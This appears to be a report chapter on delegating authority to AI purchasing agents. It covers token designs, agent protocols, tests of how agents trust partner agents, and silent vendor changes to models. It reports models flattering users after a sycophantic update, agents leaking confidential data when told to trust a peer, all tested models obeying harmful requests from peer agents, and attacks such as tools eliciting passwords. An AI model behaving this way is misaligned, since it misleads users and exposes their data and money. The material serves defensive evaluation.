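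South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes using one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a delegation token to link the two and state what the agent may do. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard based on OAuth, so companies could build on software they already have. The paper also proposes translating a user's plain-language instructions into formal rules that people can audit. For example, "Keep the delivery cheap" could become "freight only, up to €500", which D can enforce.

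Other designs let the holder narrow a token without contacting a server. Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, do this with a function called HMAC. HMAC combines a secret key with some text to produce a signature, and nobody can work backwards from the signature to the key. The buyer's server starts with a secret key K and an identifier for the token, and adds a condition c₁, "at most €2,000, before 10:15". The coordinating agent then adds c₂, "at most €500, before 10:09":

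s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

Each signature is the key used to compute the next. E's agent receives the identifier, both conditions and s₂. It can add a third condition, but it can't remove c₂, because it would need s₁ to produce a valid signature without it. D enforces every condition, so the spending limit is the smallest amount in the chain. If E's agent adds "at most €800", it can still spend only €500. The coordinating agent must send s₂ and not s₁, since anyone with s₁ can spend up to €2,000.

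Macaroons have a serious drawback when used between companies. D needs K to recompute the signatures, and anyone with K can also create new tokens. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead, so D can check the conditions without being able to issue tokens in the buyer's name. D still has to obtain the right public key, learn about revocations and keep the running total.

D can send the details of a request to a policy engine, a service that allows or refuses it according to written rules. The buyer's rules might permit at most two handovers, none after 10:15, and only for freight within the EU. NIST points to AuthZEN, a specification that gives companies a standard way to consult such a service. A shared policy engine can apply a revocation immediately and keep the running total itself. But D must be able to reach it for every payment, and all the companies must accept whoever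 runs it. Reece counts this dependence on a single administrator as a gap in current methods.

The choice depends on what the buyer is handing over. For payments, the buyer needs a running total, and D or a policy engine should keep it, since D takes part in every payment. For read access to delivery documents, tokens that the holder can narrow may be enough, because there is no total to keep and a few minutes of extra access usually do little harm.

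Often the buyer does not need to hand over spending authority. E's agent can quote a price, and the coordinating agent can pay it through D with its own token. The buyer should hand over spending authority only when E's agent has to commit money without waiting for an answer, for example to pay customs charges while the goods are in transit.

### What Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol settle

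The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, gives agents from different companies a common way to exchange messages. E publishes an agent card, a file that lists its booking agent's skills, its address and the authentication methods it accepts. Version 0.3, released in July 2025, added the option of signing the card. A valid signature shows that the holder of E's key issued the card and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the agent books freight well.

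A2A relies on existing web standards for credentials. E's server authenticates each request and then decides by its own rules whether to allow it. The core protocol defines no way for the coordinating agent to pass on €500 of an employee's authority, so the companies have to add one, such as token exchange.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Its authorisation rules are optional and build on OAuth. The November 2025 revision requires an agent's software to specify which tool server it wants a token for. The tool server must reject tokens meant for another service and must not forward the agent's token to another service. If D offers its payment tool through MCP and also uses a bank's interface, D needs a separate token for the bank. This prevents one form of the confused deputy problem, in which the bank would accept a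 token the buyer intended only for D. But the rules cover a single connection between an agent and a tool, and they don't let D verify how the agent got its authority.

MCP also lets a tool ask the user for more information through the agent, a feature called elicitation. D's payment tool could use this to ask which of two cost centres should pay. NIST warns that a tool could also ask for a password, which an agent could then use to impersonate the user. MCP's documentation advises against using elicitation for sensitive information. The buyer can also block any elicitation request that asks for credentials.

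### When one side rejects the agent

These protocols help only if both companies agree to use them. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. It argued that outside shopping agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision about whether to admit them. Perplexity argued that an agent acting on a customer's instructions has the same permissions as the customer.

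Each company meant permission from a different party. The customer had allowed the agent to shop, but Amazon had not agreed to let it in. A token with separate fields for the customer and the agent would have shown Amazon who was asking, but it could not have settled whether Amazon had to accept the request.

The law on losses is also unsettled. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told a 2026 conference that credit card regulations currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The article adds that lawmakers and courts developed the law of delegation for human representatives, such as estate agents. A buyer that pays by bank transfer should therefore specify in its contracts with D and E who bears the loss if someone misuses a token.

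### Permissions and model versions

No standard field in token exchange, A2A or MCP's authorisation rules ties a permission to a model version. An "act" field identifies only the agent. An A2A card includes a version number for the agent, but E chooses that number and can replace the model without changing it. A signature on the card would not reveal the replacement.

The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, lists "identity drift" as a risk, meaning that an agent's capabilities have changed and no longer match its old authorisation. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity bound to verifiable claims, such as the signature of its current code and model. A service would check these claims every time the agent performed a critical operation. If vendor A pointed its alias at a new snapshot, the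 signature would no longer match, and D could refuse to pay until the buyer had tested the new snapshot.

The buyer can't produce such a signature for the coordinating agent's model, because that model runs on A's machines. A would have to supply attestation, which is signed evidence of what software or model is running. Without it, the buyer can record the tested snapshot's name in its authorisation server and set it to issue tokens only while the agent's configuration contains that name. This catches changes that the buyer's own staff make. It fails if the configuration contains an alias, and it depends on A to keep a dated snapshot fixed.

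The buyer doesn't even have a configuration to inspect for E's agent. Its contract could require E to put a model version in the agent's identity token, but the token would prove only that E had claimed the agent was running that version.

### NIST's ten tenets

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for advice on these problems in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Its questions included how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and whether companies could update their authorisation rules when an agent gained new tools. The centre received around 650 replies by email. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said the larger group of respondents preferred to extend existing standards, while others wanted a more radical break. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, described a mismatch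 between the fine-grained control people expect and what companies have implemented.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presents ten tenets for both company and consumer agents. Booth wrote the post with three colleagues, and NIST published it on 27 October 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets. Under them, every agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and others should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. Companies should separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. They should also record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter and that shows any tampering.

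According to the summary, stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege (giving an agent no more access than it needs), separate policies and deterministic access decisions. In the case of the forged €1,900 invoice, delegation gives D a record that an employee authorised an order from supplier C, and least privilege limits the token to payments into C's known account. D's software enforces this limit separately from the language model, and because the decision is deterministic, D refuses to pay the fraudster's account every time. If the token allowed payments to any account, D would still pay the fraudster, even with a full record of who authorised the order.

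NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten tenets. For the buyer, they fall short least inside its own company. NIST's post of August 2026 notes that companies can already issue tokens that work only for a particular service, and the buyer can use these today for the coordinating agent and D. Reece's draft suggests that standards and technology fall much further short for E's subcontractors. The NCCoE plans to test commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with example systems. Meanwhile, the buyer should let E's agent spend money only under a prior agreement with E and D, and should not let it pass that authority on.

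## Testing how an agent treats the agents it works with

Suppose every token and limit in the buyer's system is correct. The document-reading agent reports that C charges €41 per filter when the quotation says €14, and the coordinating agent orders forty for €1,640. D's software would not block the order, because C is in the supplier file and the total is below €2,000. The coordinating agent had permission to open the quotation and check the price, but was not required to.

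Within its permissions, an agent decides whose answers to accept, when to check them and how much to tell the other side. Credentials don't govern these choices. *SoK* (2026), a security survey of commerce between agents, points out that credentials also don't convey an agent's operating policies.

The buyer can measure these tendencies before deployment by testing how the agent behaves, but not by asking it. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach et al., 2025) compared three models' answers to a trust questionnaire with how they invested money and how easily another agent persuaded them. The trust they professed was either barely correlated with their behaviour or strongly negatively correlated with it.

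### What an agent will pay to check

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how often an agent pays to check a partner's work. Four agents play a series of escape-room games. Each starts with four coins and one arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers together form the password. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to another agent's puzzle, but not the answer itself. In each round it has three options:

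- It can pass.
- It can pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it.
- It can volunteer a password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the others get nothing.

The model under test plays three of the agents, and a script plays the fourth, D. The other agents have to infer that D was wrong, either from conflicting endorsements of D's answer or from the death of a volunteer.

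Some models check a lot whatever their partner does, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless copy of itself. The copy gets the same prompt but not the running summary of earlier games that the normal version keeps. Chen measured trust as how many fewer checks the normal version makes than the copy when D is always right. The table gives the average number of checks per game for six snapshots.

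| Snapshot | Memoryless copy | D always right | Reduction | After D fails in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

Four snapshots cut their checks by roughly 60–85%. GPT-5.4-mini's reduction was smaller, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear reduction. The vendor is a poor predictor of how much a snapshot cuts its checks, since OpenAI and Google each had one snapshot that cut them sharply and one that did not.

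Opus and Sonnet resumed some of their checks after D began to fail. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus made 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet made 2.87. A single failure in the first game affected the models differently. Gemini Pro checked as much as its memoryless copy for the rest of the run, while Sonnet checked no more than it did with a perfect partner.

The models also differed in which agents they checked. After one failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% for its memoryless copy. Opus and Sonnet aimed only about a quarter at D and rechecked the whole team. In the purchasing system, after a misread invoice, an agent that behaved like Opus might also check C's delivery dates more often, and the buyer would pay for those checks.

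Two failures in a row had more effect than two failures far apart. When D failed in games one and two, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D. When D failed in games one and five, the share was 24%, about the same as after a single failure. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed. Chen suggests that an agent remembers its partner as a short story, and that adjacent failures fit the story "D is unreliable" better than scattered ones. An agent that simply counted errors would not check D less after the scattered failures, since they were equally numerous and one was more recent.

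This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Three of the nine games in the scattered average came before the second failure, which exaggerates the contrast. Opus also aimed only 27% of its checks at D when the two adjacent failures came in games four and five, though that average includes the three games before the failures.

Agents that checked constantly did badly in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in all six scenarios, and GPT-5.1 had the highest. Across the scenarios with failures, Flash made 5.61 checks per game and 44% of its agents survived, while GPT-5.1 made 1.87 checks and 84% survived. An agent that spends a round on a check can't volunteer a password in that round, and when nobody volunteers, the game eliminates someone. Under 1% of Flash's agents died from a wrong password, compared with about 5% of GPT-5.1's, but the penalty for nobody volunteering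 caused 99% of the deaths among Flash's agents.

Less checking may not always be better. A purchasing agent that waits an hour before ordering filters usually loses nothing, and Flash is a smaller model that may have played badly for other reasons. Gemini Pro's results are more useful to testers. It scored 3.79 coins per agent with a reliable partner, almost level with GPT-5.1, but fell to 1.92 when D failed twice in a row, a drop that a test with only a reliable partner would have missed.

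Chen ran each failure schedule ten times and the reliable partner five times, and used at least 50 games for each memoryless copy. These runs are enough to establish the four large reductions, but Chen treats differences between models as descriptive. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, D followed a fixed script, and the scores depend on the penalties for checking and waiting.

### When a test is worth its price

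The escape-room game measures how much an agent checks but doesn't establish how much it should. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* calculates the best choice at each of the three decisions in a scenario. It can do this because each of its 324 scenarios states how reliable the partners are, what each action costs and what the agent will learn from it. Depending on the model, all three decisions were right in 56.5% to 96.9% of scenarios.

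The value of a test is the amount by which it reduces the expected cost of everything that follows:

value of a test = expected cost without it − expected cost with it, before its fee

The test is worth buying if this value exceeds the fee. The buyer's rule for checking orders is a simple case of this, in which the value is p · d · L and the fee is c. In another case, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, six of the seven, paid 0.30 for a test that let an archive team try out a junior source. The expected cost is 10.0086 without the test and 9.9624 with it, before the fee, so the test is worth 0.0462, less than a sixth of its price.

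A test is worth nothing if no result could change the agent's next step. For example, if an engineer has to review every €5,000 order, and would do so just as thoroughly whatever the test showed, the coordinating agent gains nothing from testing C's technical advice first. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was to skip the test, the seven models bought a total of 108 tests, and 61 of those would have been worthless even if they had been free.

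| Model | All three decisions right | Bought an unneeded test (of 32) | Skipped a useful test (of 42) | Best first step for learning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
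| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

The last column covers scenarios in which an agent could learn about a partner through ordinary work. For example, an agent could reserve the routes that two advisers suggested, at an immediate expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser at 1.860. Reserving both routes would show only whether at least one worked, while relying on one adviser would show whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 took the better first step in only one of these 15 scenarios. But it bought an explicit audit in all seven matched scenarios where the audit offered the same information, so the number of checks an agent makes is a poor measure of its judgement.

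An agent can also react in the right direction and still spend too much. In one pair of cases, the best choice was the default contract if a partner had passed a quality check and a more expensive performance contract if it had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after the pass and a more protective guaranteed contract after the failure. A test that only checked for a change in behaviour would have passed both models.

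Another scenario is close to the buyer's own problem, because the partner's software changes midway. An agent has to complete three jobs, and the first and last are of the same type. For that type, the partner is good with probability 70%. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner, which makes it equally likely to be good or weak. If the first job succeeded, the calculation is:

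Chance that the partner was good: 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09) = 87.5%

Chance after the software change: 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50% = 72.5%

Chance that the last job succeeds: 0.725 × 90% + 0.275 × 30% = 73.5%

A failure on the last job costs 12, so the expected loss is 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. A guaranteed backup costs 3.50, so the agent should still use the partner. If the first job had failed, the expected loss would be 5.88, and the agent should pay for the backup. The old record is still somewhat informative after the change, but if the chance of a reset were above about 52%, even a successful first job would not justify using the partner again.

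Giving a model the exact probabilities does not reliably improve its decisions. In a follow-up on 24 scenarios, doing so corrected six of Claude Haiku 4.5's wrong decisions but turned five correct ones into mistakes.

The benchmark ran each scenario only once per model, so it doesn't show how much a model's choices vary between runs. Like the escape-room game, it is a simulation with stated rules, whereas a real purchasing agent doesn't know that its partner is good with probability 70%. Both studies are good evidence that models differ in how they treat partners, but neither is enough to predict how much money a particular purchasing agent would lose.

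### Choosing whom to believe and what to tell them

When two partners disagree, an agent may have to rely on their track records. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave models the answers of several peers, along with those peers' answers from earlier rounds. Frontier models identified the most reliable peer with over 85% precision. Small models trained only to get the final answer right learned little from the history.

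The researchers demonstrated this by reversing the peers' roles, so that the one with the good record was wrong and the one with the bad record was right. One small model's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, which means it had mostly been judging the current answers. The researchers then had models assess the peers' records before seeing the new question, which usually improved accuracy when one peer was trying to help and the others were deceptive. But under the same reversal, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. An agent that makes good use of a partner's record is also more exposed to last-mile betrayal. The main test sets had only 90 and 40 questions, and one peer was always strong, which a buyer can't assume.

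Buyl and colleagues found that a few rounds of friendly conversation generally made models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same. Both sides always ran on the same model, so the effect might differ when the agents come from different vendors. C could easily make its sales agent chatty.

An agent that trusts its partner may disclose more than the task needs. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 1,488 conversations between an agent that held confidential data and another that asked for help with a task. A project manager's agent, for example, might need the team's total payroll but not each person's salary. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to low, medium or high. From low to high trust, the share of conversations in which the first agent disclosed too much rose from 5% to 41% for a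 GPT model and from 5% to 71% for Llama-3-8B.

Part of this effect was built in, because the high-trust setting loosened the rules for refusing a request. The result is still relevant to a buyer whose instructions describe C as "a trusted long-term partner", since that wording may lead the model to share more. At the lowest trust setting, the same DeepSeek model disclosed too much in 12% of conversations under one software framework and 38% under another. A second agent that reviewed messages before they went out reduced disclosure at high trust from 50% to 40% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 36% for Llama. Keeping a rival's prices out of the agent's memory altogether is better than relying on this review.

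Models have also carried out harmful requests from a peer agent. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models, and all of them did so.

### A test before deployment

The buyer can build its own test from these methods. It runs the coordinating agent with its real instructions and tools, except for a dummy payment tool, and replaces the agent's partners with scripts. The agent can open any original document for a €3 charge. Each order has a deadline, so endless checking would also make the order late. One run has twelve orders, and the agent keeps its memory from one order to the next.

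The buyer first needs a baseline, for which it runs the same orders and clears the agent's memory after each one. It then tests three kinds of partner:

| Partner | Script | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Right on all twelve orders | How far the agent reduces its checks, and whether it stops completely |
| Failing | Wrong on orders 5 and 6, on orders 2 and 9, or only on the last and largest order | How the agent reacts to errors, and how much one late error costs |
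| Changed midway | New version after order 6, with or without notice, and with or without more errors | Whether the agent reacts to the notice, to the errors or to neither |

The version change needs both settings, because an agent might check more after any notice, even if the partner's answers are as good as before. Without a notice, the buyer can count how many wrong answers the agent accepts before it starts to check again. A version change with no notice and no extra errors is the same as the reliable partner case, so only three versions of this script need new runs.

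The buyer should repeat each script at least ten times. Ten runs of twelve orders count as ten independent observations rather than 120, because the agent's memory carries over from one order to the next within a run. The buyer should also decide in advance which results it would accept, or it may be tempted to excuse a bad one.

For each order, the buyer should record:

- which answers the agent checked, and which partner supplied them
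- whether it accepted a wrong answer, and what that would have cost
- how long it took, and whether it placed the order at all
- what information it sent that the task didn't require

To test what the agent discloses, the buyer can put a made-up price quote from C's rival in the agent's memory and have the scripted sales agent ask about it after some small talk.

The buyer should weigh mistakes by their cost, not just count them. In a separate set of orders, it can tell the agent that the partner is wrong 2% of the time and that a check catches 80% of errors, so that the best choice for each order is known. A check on an order with €20 at stake then wastes €2.68 on average, and skipping a check on an order with €5,000 at stake loses €77 on average. Sixty unnecessary checks on these small orders would waste €161, while ten skipped checks on the large ones would lose €770.

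If the agent skips checks that would save more than they cost, the software rule for checks has to make up for the missing ones. It may be sensible for the agent to stop checking a reliable partner on small orders, as long as the buyer's random checks continue and don't rely on the same model.

The record should include the snapshot, the instructions, the initial memory and the version of the surrounding software, because changing any of them could change the results. C's real sales agent can take part only if C agrees. Otherwise, the buyer learns how its own agent treats an agent like C's, but not how C's agent treats the buyer.

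## How a supplied model or tool changes without notice

The buyer's tests show how its components behaved on the day of the test. With ordinary software, the results stay useful for longer because each new release has a new version number and the customer decides when to install it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that rented models don't work this way. The vendor can update a model's weights (its trained parameters), its safety rules and the servers that run it while customers keep calling the same address. A silent change is a change in a component's behavior that nobody has told its users about.

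A vendor can change a model without notice and without intending to deceive anyone. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe such changes as part of normal maintenance, safety improvements, capacity management and gradual releases. A model name only routes a request to a service, which the vendor assembles from weights, hidden instructions, filters, software and hardware. The vendor can change any of these without changing the name.

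| Cause | What changes | Example in the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor moves an alias | The snapshot behind the name | A points "A-large" at its September snapshot |
| Vendor retrains the model | The weights | A releases further training under the same product name |
| Host lowers the precision | The number of bits that store each weight | B stores the document-reading model in 4 bits instead of 16 |
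| Serving software develops a fault | How the weights run | A sends some requests to wrongly configured servers |
| Vendor edits a system prompt or safety filter | Instructions and checks around the model | A's filter begins to refuse orders for laboratory supplies |
| Vendor reroutes a request | The model that answers that request | An older model answers whatever A's filter has flagged |
| Host or reseller substitutes a model | The model that answers in general | B runs a cheaper model under the old name |
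| Tool vendor edits its server | The tool's code or description | D's payment tool starts to expect cents instead of euros |

### A new model under an old name

A vendor can move an alias to a different model by editing a record, and the change applies from the next request. From March to May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent 11,600 identical requests to each of six OpenAI model names and recorded the "system_fingerprint", a code returned with each answer that identifies the configuration behind it. Of the codes that appeared for the alias "gpt-4o", 88% also appeared for the August 2024 snapshot, and none appeared for the May or November 2024 snapshots. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which says the alias pointed to the August snapshot. Customers therefore can't assume that an alias points to the newest snapshot.

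A vendor can also retrain a model and release it under the same product name, without showing users a snapshot name. In April 2025, OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

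OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more sycophantic. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

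Changing the weight given to user ratings in training can make a model more flattering. Suppose the main training signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

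OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before release, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tested it by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive. The user trial and the training both drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users who reward flattery in one will probably reward it in the other.

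OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a vendor puts before a conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier model, which took about a day. In less than a week, a user could have used three different configurations called GPT-4o.

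Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It added sycophancy to its release tests, planned an opt-in trial phase, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

A similar change could be expensive in the purchasing system. A more agreeable coordinating agent might accept C's claim that only the premium filter will work, or agree to a technician's unjustified request for express delivery. Every order could still be under €2,000. The buyer's 300 replays would not reveal the problem if nobody in those orders had put pressure on the agent.

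### The same weights, run differently

A host can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. If B's document-reading model has 70 billion parameters, they take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so B can run the 4-bit copy on fewer or cheaper chips. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so B has to round the parameters much more coarsely. This rounding, called quantisation, slightly alters the probability of each possible next word or digit. It may make no difference on a clear invoice, but on a blurred scan a 3 and an 8 may be almost equally likely, and the rounding can change which one the model writes.

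*Ventor-QTest* (2026), which proposes a way to verify hosts, treats undisclosed quantisation separately from fraud, because a host may use it without intending to deceive. Even honest hosts that use the right weights at full precision can differ in how they split up text, handle settings, group requests or do arithmetic.

Faults in this software can be very hard to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025 and made some of its Claude models worse.

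The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message, so some users were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

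The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error sometimes gave a high probability to characters that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and 2 September for Sonnet 4.

The third fault began with an earlier bug. Claude's software computes the probability of each possible next word in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, converted some of the steps to 32 bits. The two sets of steps could then give different results for which word was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped that word altogether. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing that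 it had fixed the underlying problem. Removing the workaround exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely words. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, though it reversed the change there too.

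Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open its investigation until late that month. The first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the failed conversations. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

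A fault like the first one is hard to see in an average failure rate. Suppose an agent normally fails on 2% of orders, but on 20% when its request reaches the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only to 2.14%, which no buyer would notice in a few hundred orders. If 16% are misrouted, it rises to 4.88%.

The effect also depended on the host, so two buyers of the same model could have had quite different experiences in the same week. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect outside platforms.

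A dated snapshot would not have prevented any of this, since the weights did not cause it. Ristea and Mavroudis found that configurations also vary under dated names. Over two months, the four dated OpenAI snapshots in their survey each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 18.8% of a snapshot's answers. A different code doesn't prove that the answers changed, and OpenAI has never fully documented what the code means, but the variation suggests that a fixed name covers a large and changing set of server configurations. OpenAI has since deprecated the field that contains the code, and its newer programming interface doesn't return it.

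### New instructions and filters around the model

A vendor can change a system prompt in minutes, which is why OpenAI used a prompt change as its first remedy for GPT-4o. Mistaken or malicious changes can reach users just as fast. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the Grok chatbot on the social network X received a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

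An unannounced change to a model may reach only some of a vendor's customers. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far models endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, Grok 4 scored between 10 and 92 on its website, averaging 33.2. Two weeks later, all its scores there were between 70 and 75. Over the same period, its average through the API, which other companies' programs use to call the model, stayed at 24.8. The paper attributes the shift to a silent configuration change. The steady API score makes this plausible, and Elon Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts around that time, but xAI published no documentation that could confirm it. Whatever the cause, a buyer that tests a model on the vendor's website may learn little about the version its own agent calls.

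The best-documented vendor account from 2026 also concerns software around the model. Users of Claude Code had complained for weeks that its answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
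- On 26 March, it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it at every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. In one later test, this lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

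A message in the program explained the first change, a new default, but most users left the setting as it was. The other two changes got past Anthropic's reviews and tests. An unrelated internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning had hidden the deletion bug, and the usual tests were too narrow to catch the effect of the new line. Because each change affected different users at different times, together they again looked like a vague general decline.

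At least one person outside Anthropic had measured the change in Claude Code. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm everything in her analysis.

Anthropic says the changes did not affect its API, but they did reach the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. If vendor A had a similar incident, it would affect a buyer that had built its coordinating agent with A's kit, but not one that called A's model directly. An agent with the deletion bug might reject a supplier for a good reason and lose that reason within an hour.

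Safety filters can alter answers too. Fortune (2026) reported on a restriction in Claude Fable 5 that deliberately weakened answers to requests about advanced AI development. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the model's system card, but described the intervention there as "not visible to the user". It soon reversed the policy. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on 11 June, Anthropic explained that invisible filters had let it release the model quickly with few false alarms, but called this "the wrong tradeoff". It said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8.

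### When another model answers

In a fallback, the vendor's filter flags a request and a different model handles it. *Cyber Safety*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, says requests that look like cybersecurity work may go to GPT-5.2 instead of the model the user chose. OpenAI expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledges that its detection systems can mistake other work for cybersecurity. Fallbacks that are rare overall can still affect one customer a lot. If the buyer runs a laboratory and A's biology filter wrongly flags its routine orders as dangerous, most of them could go to a model the buyer has never tested.

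The buyer's software also has to recognise a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that the filter declines returns a normal response, not an error, with the reason in a separate field. A program that checks only for errors may treat the refusal as the coordinating agent's answer and look for a price in it. If the buyer has set up a fallback, Anthropic lists any second model in the record of the request, so the buyer can find out which model answered if its software reads that record.

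These automatic fallbacks work only through Anthropic's own API, according to the documentation for Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning. The same flagged order might therefore get an answer from an older model through one host and a refusal through another.

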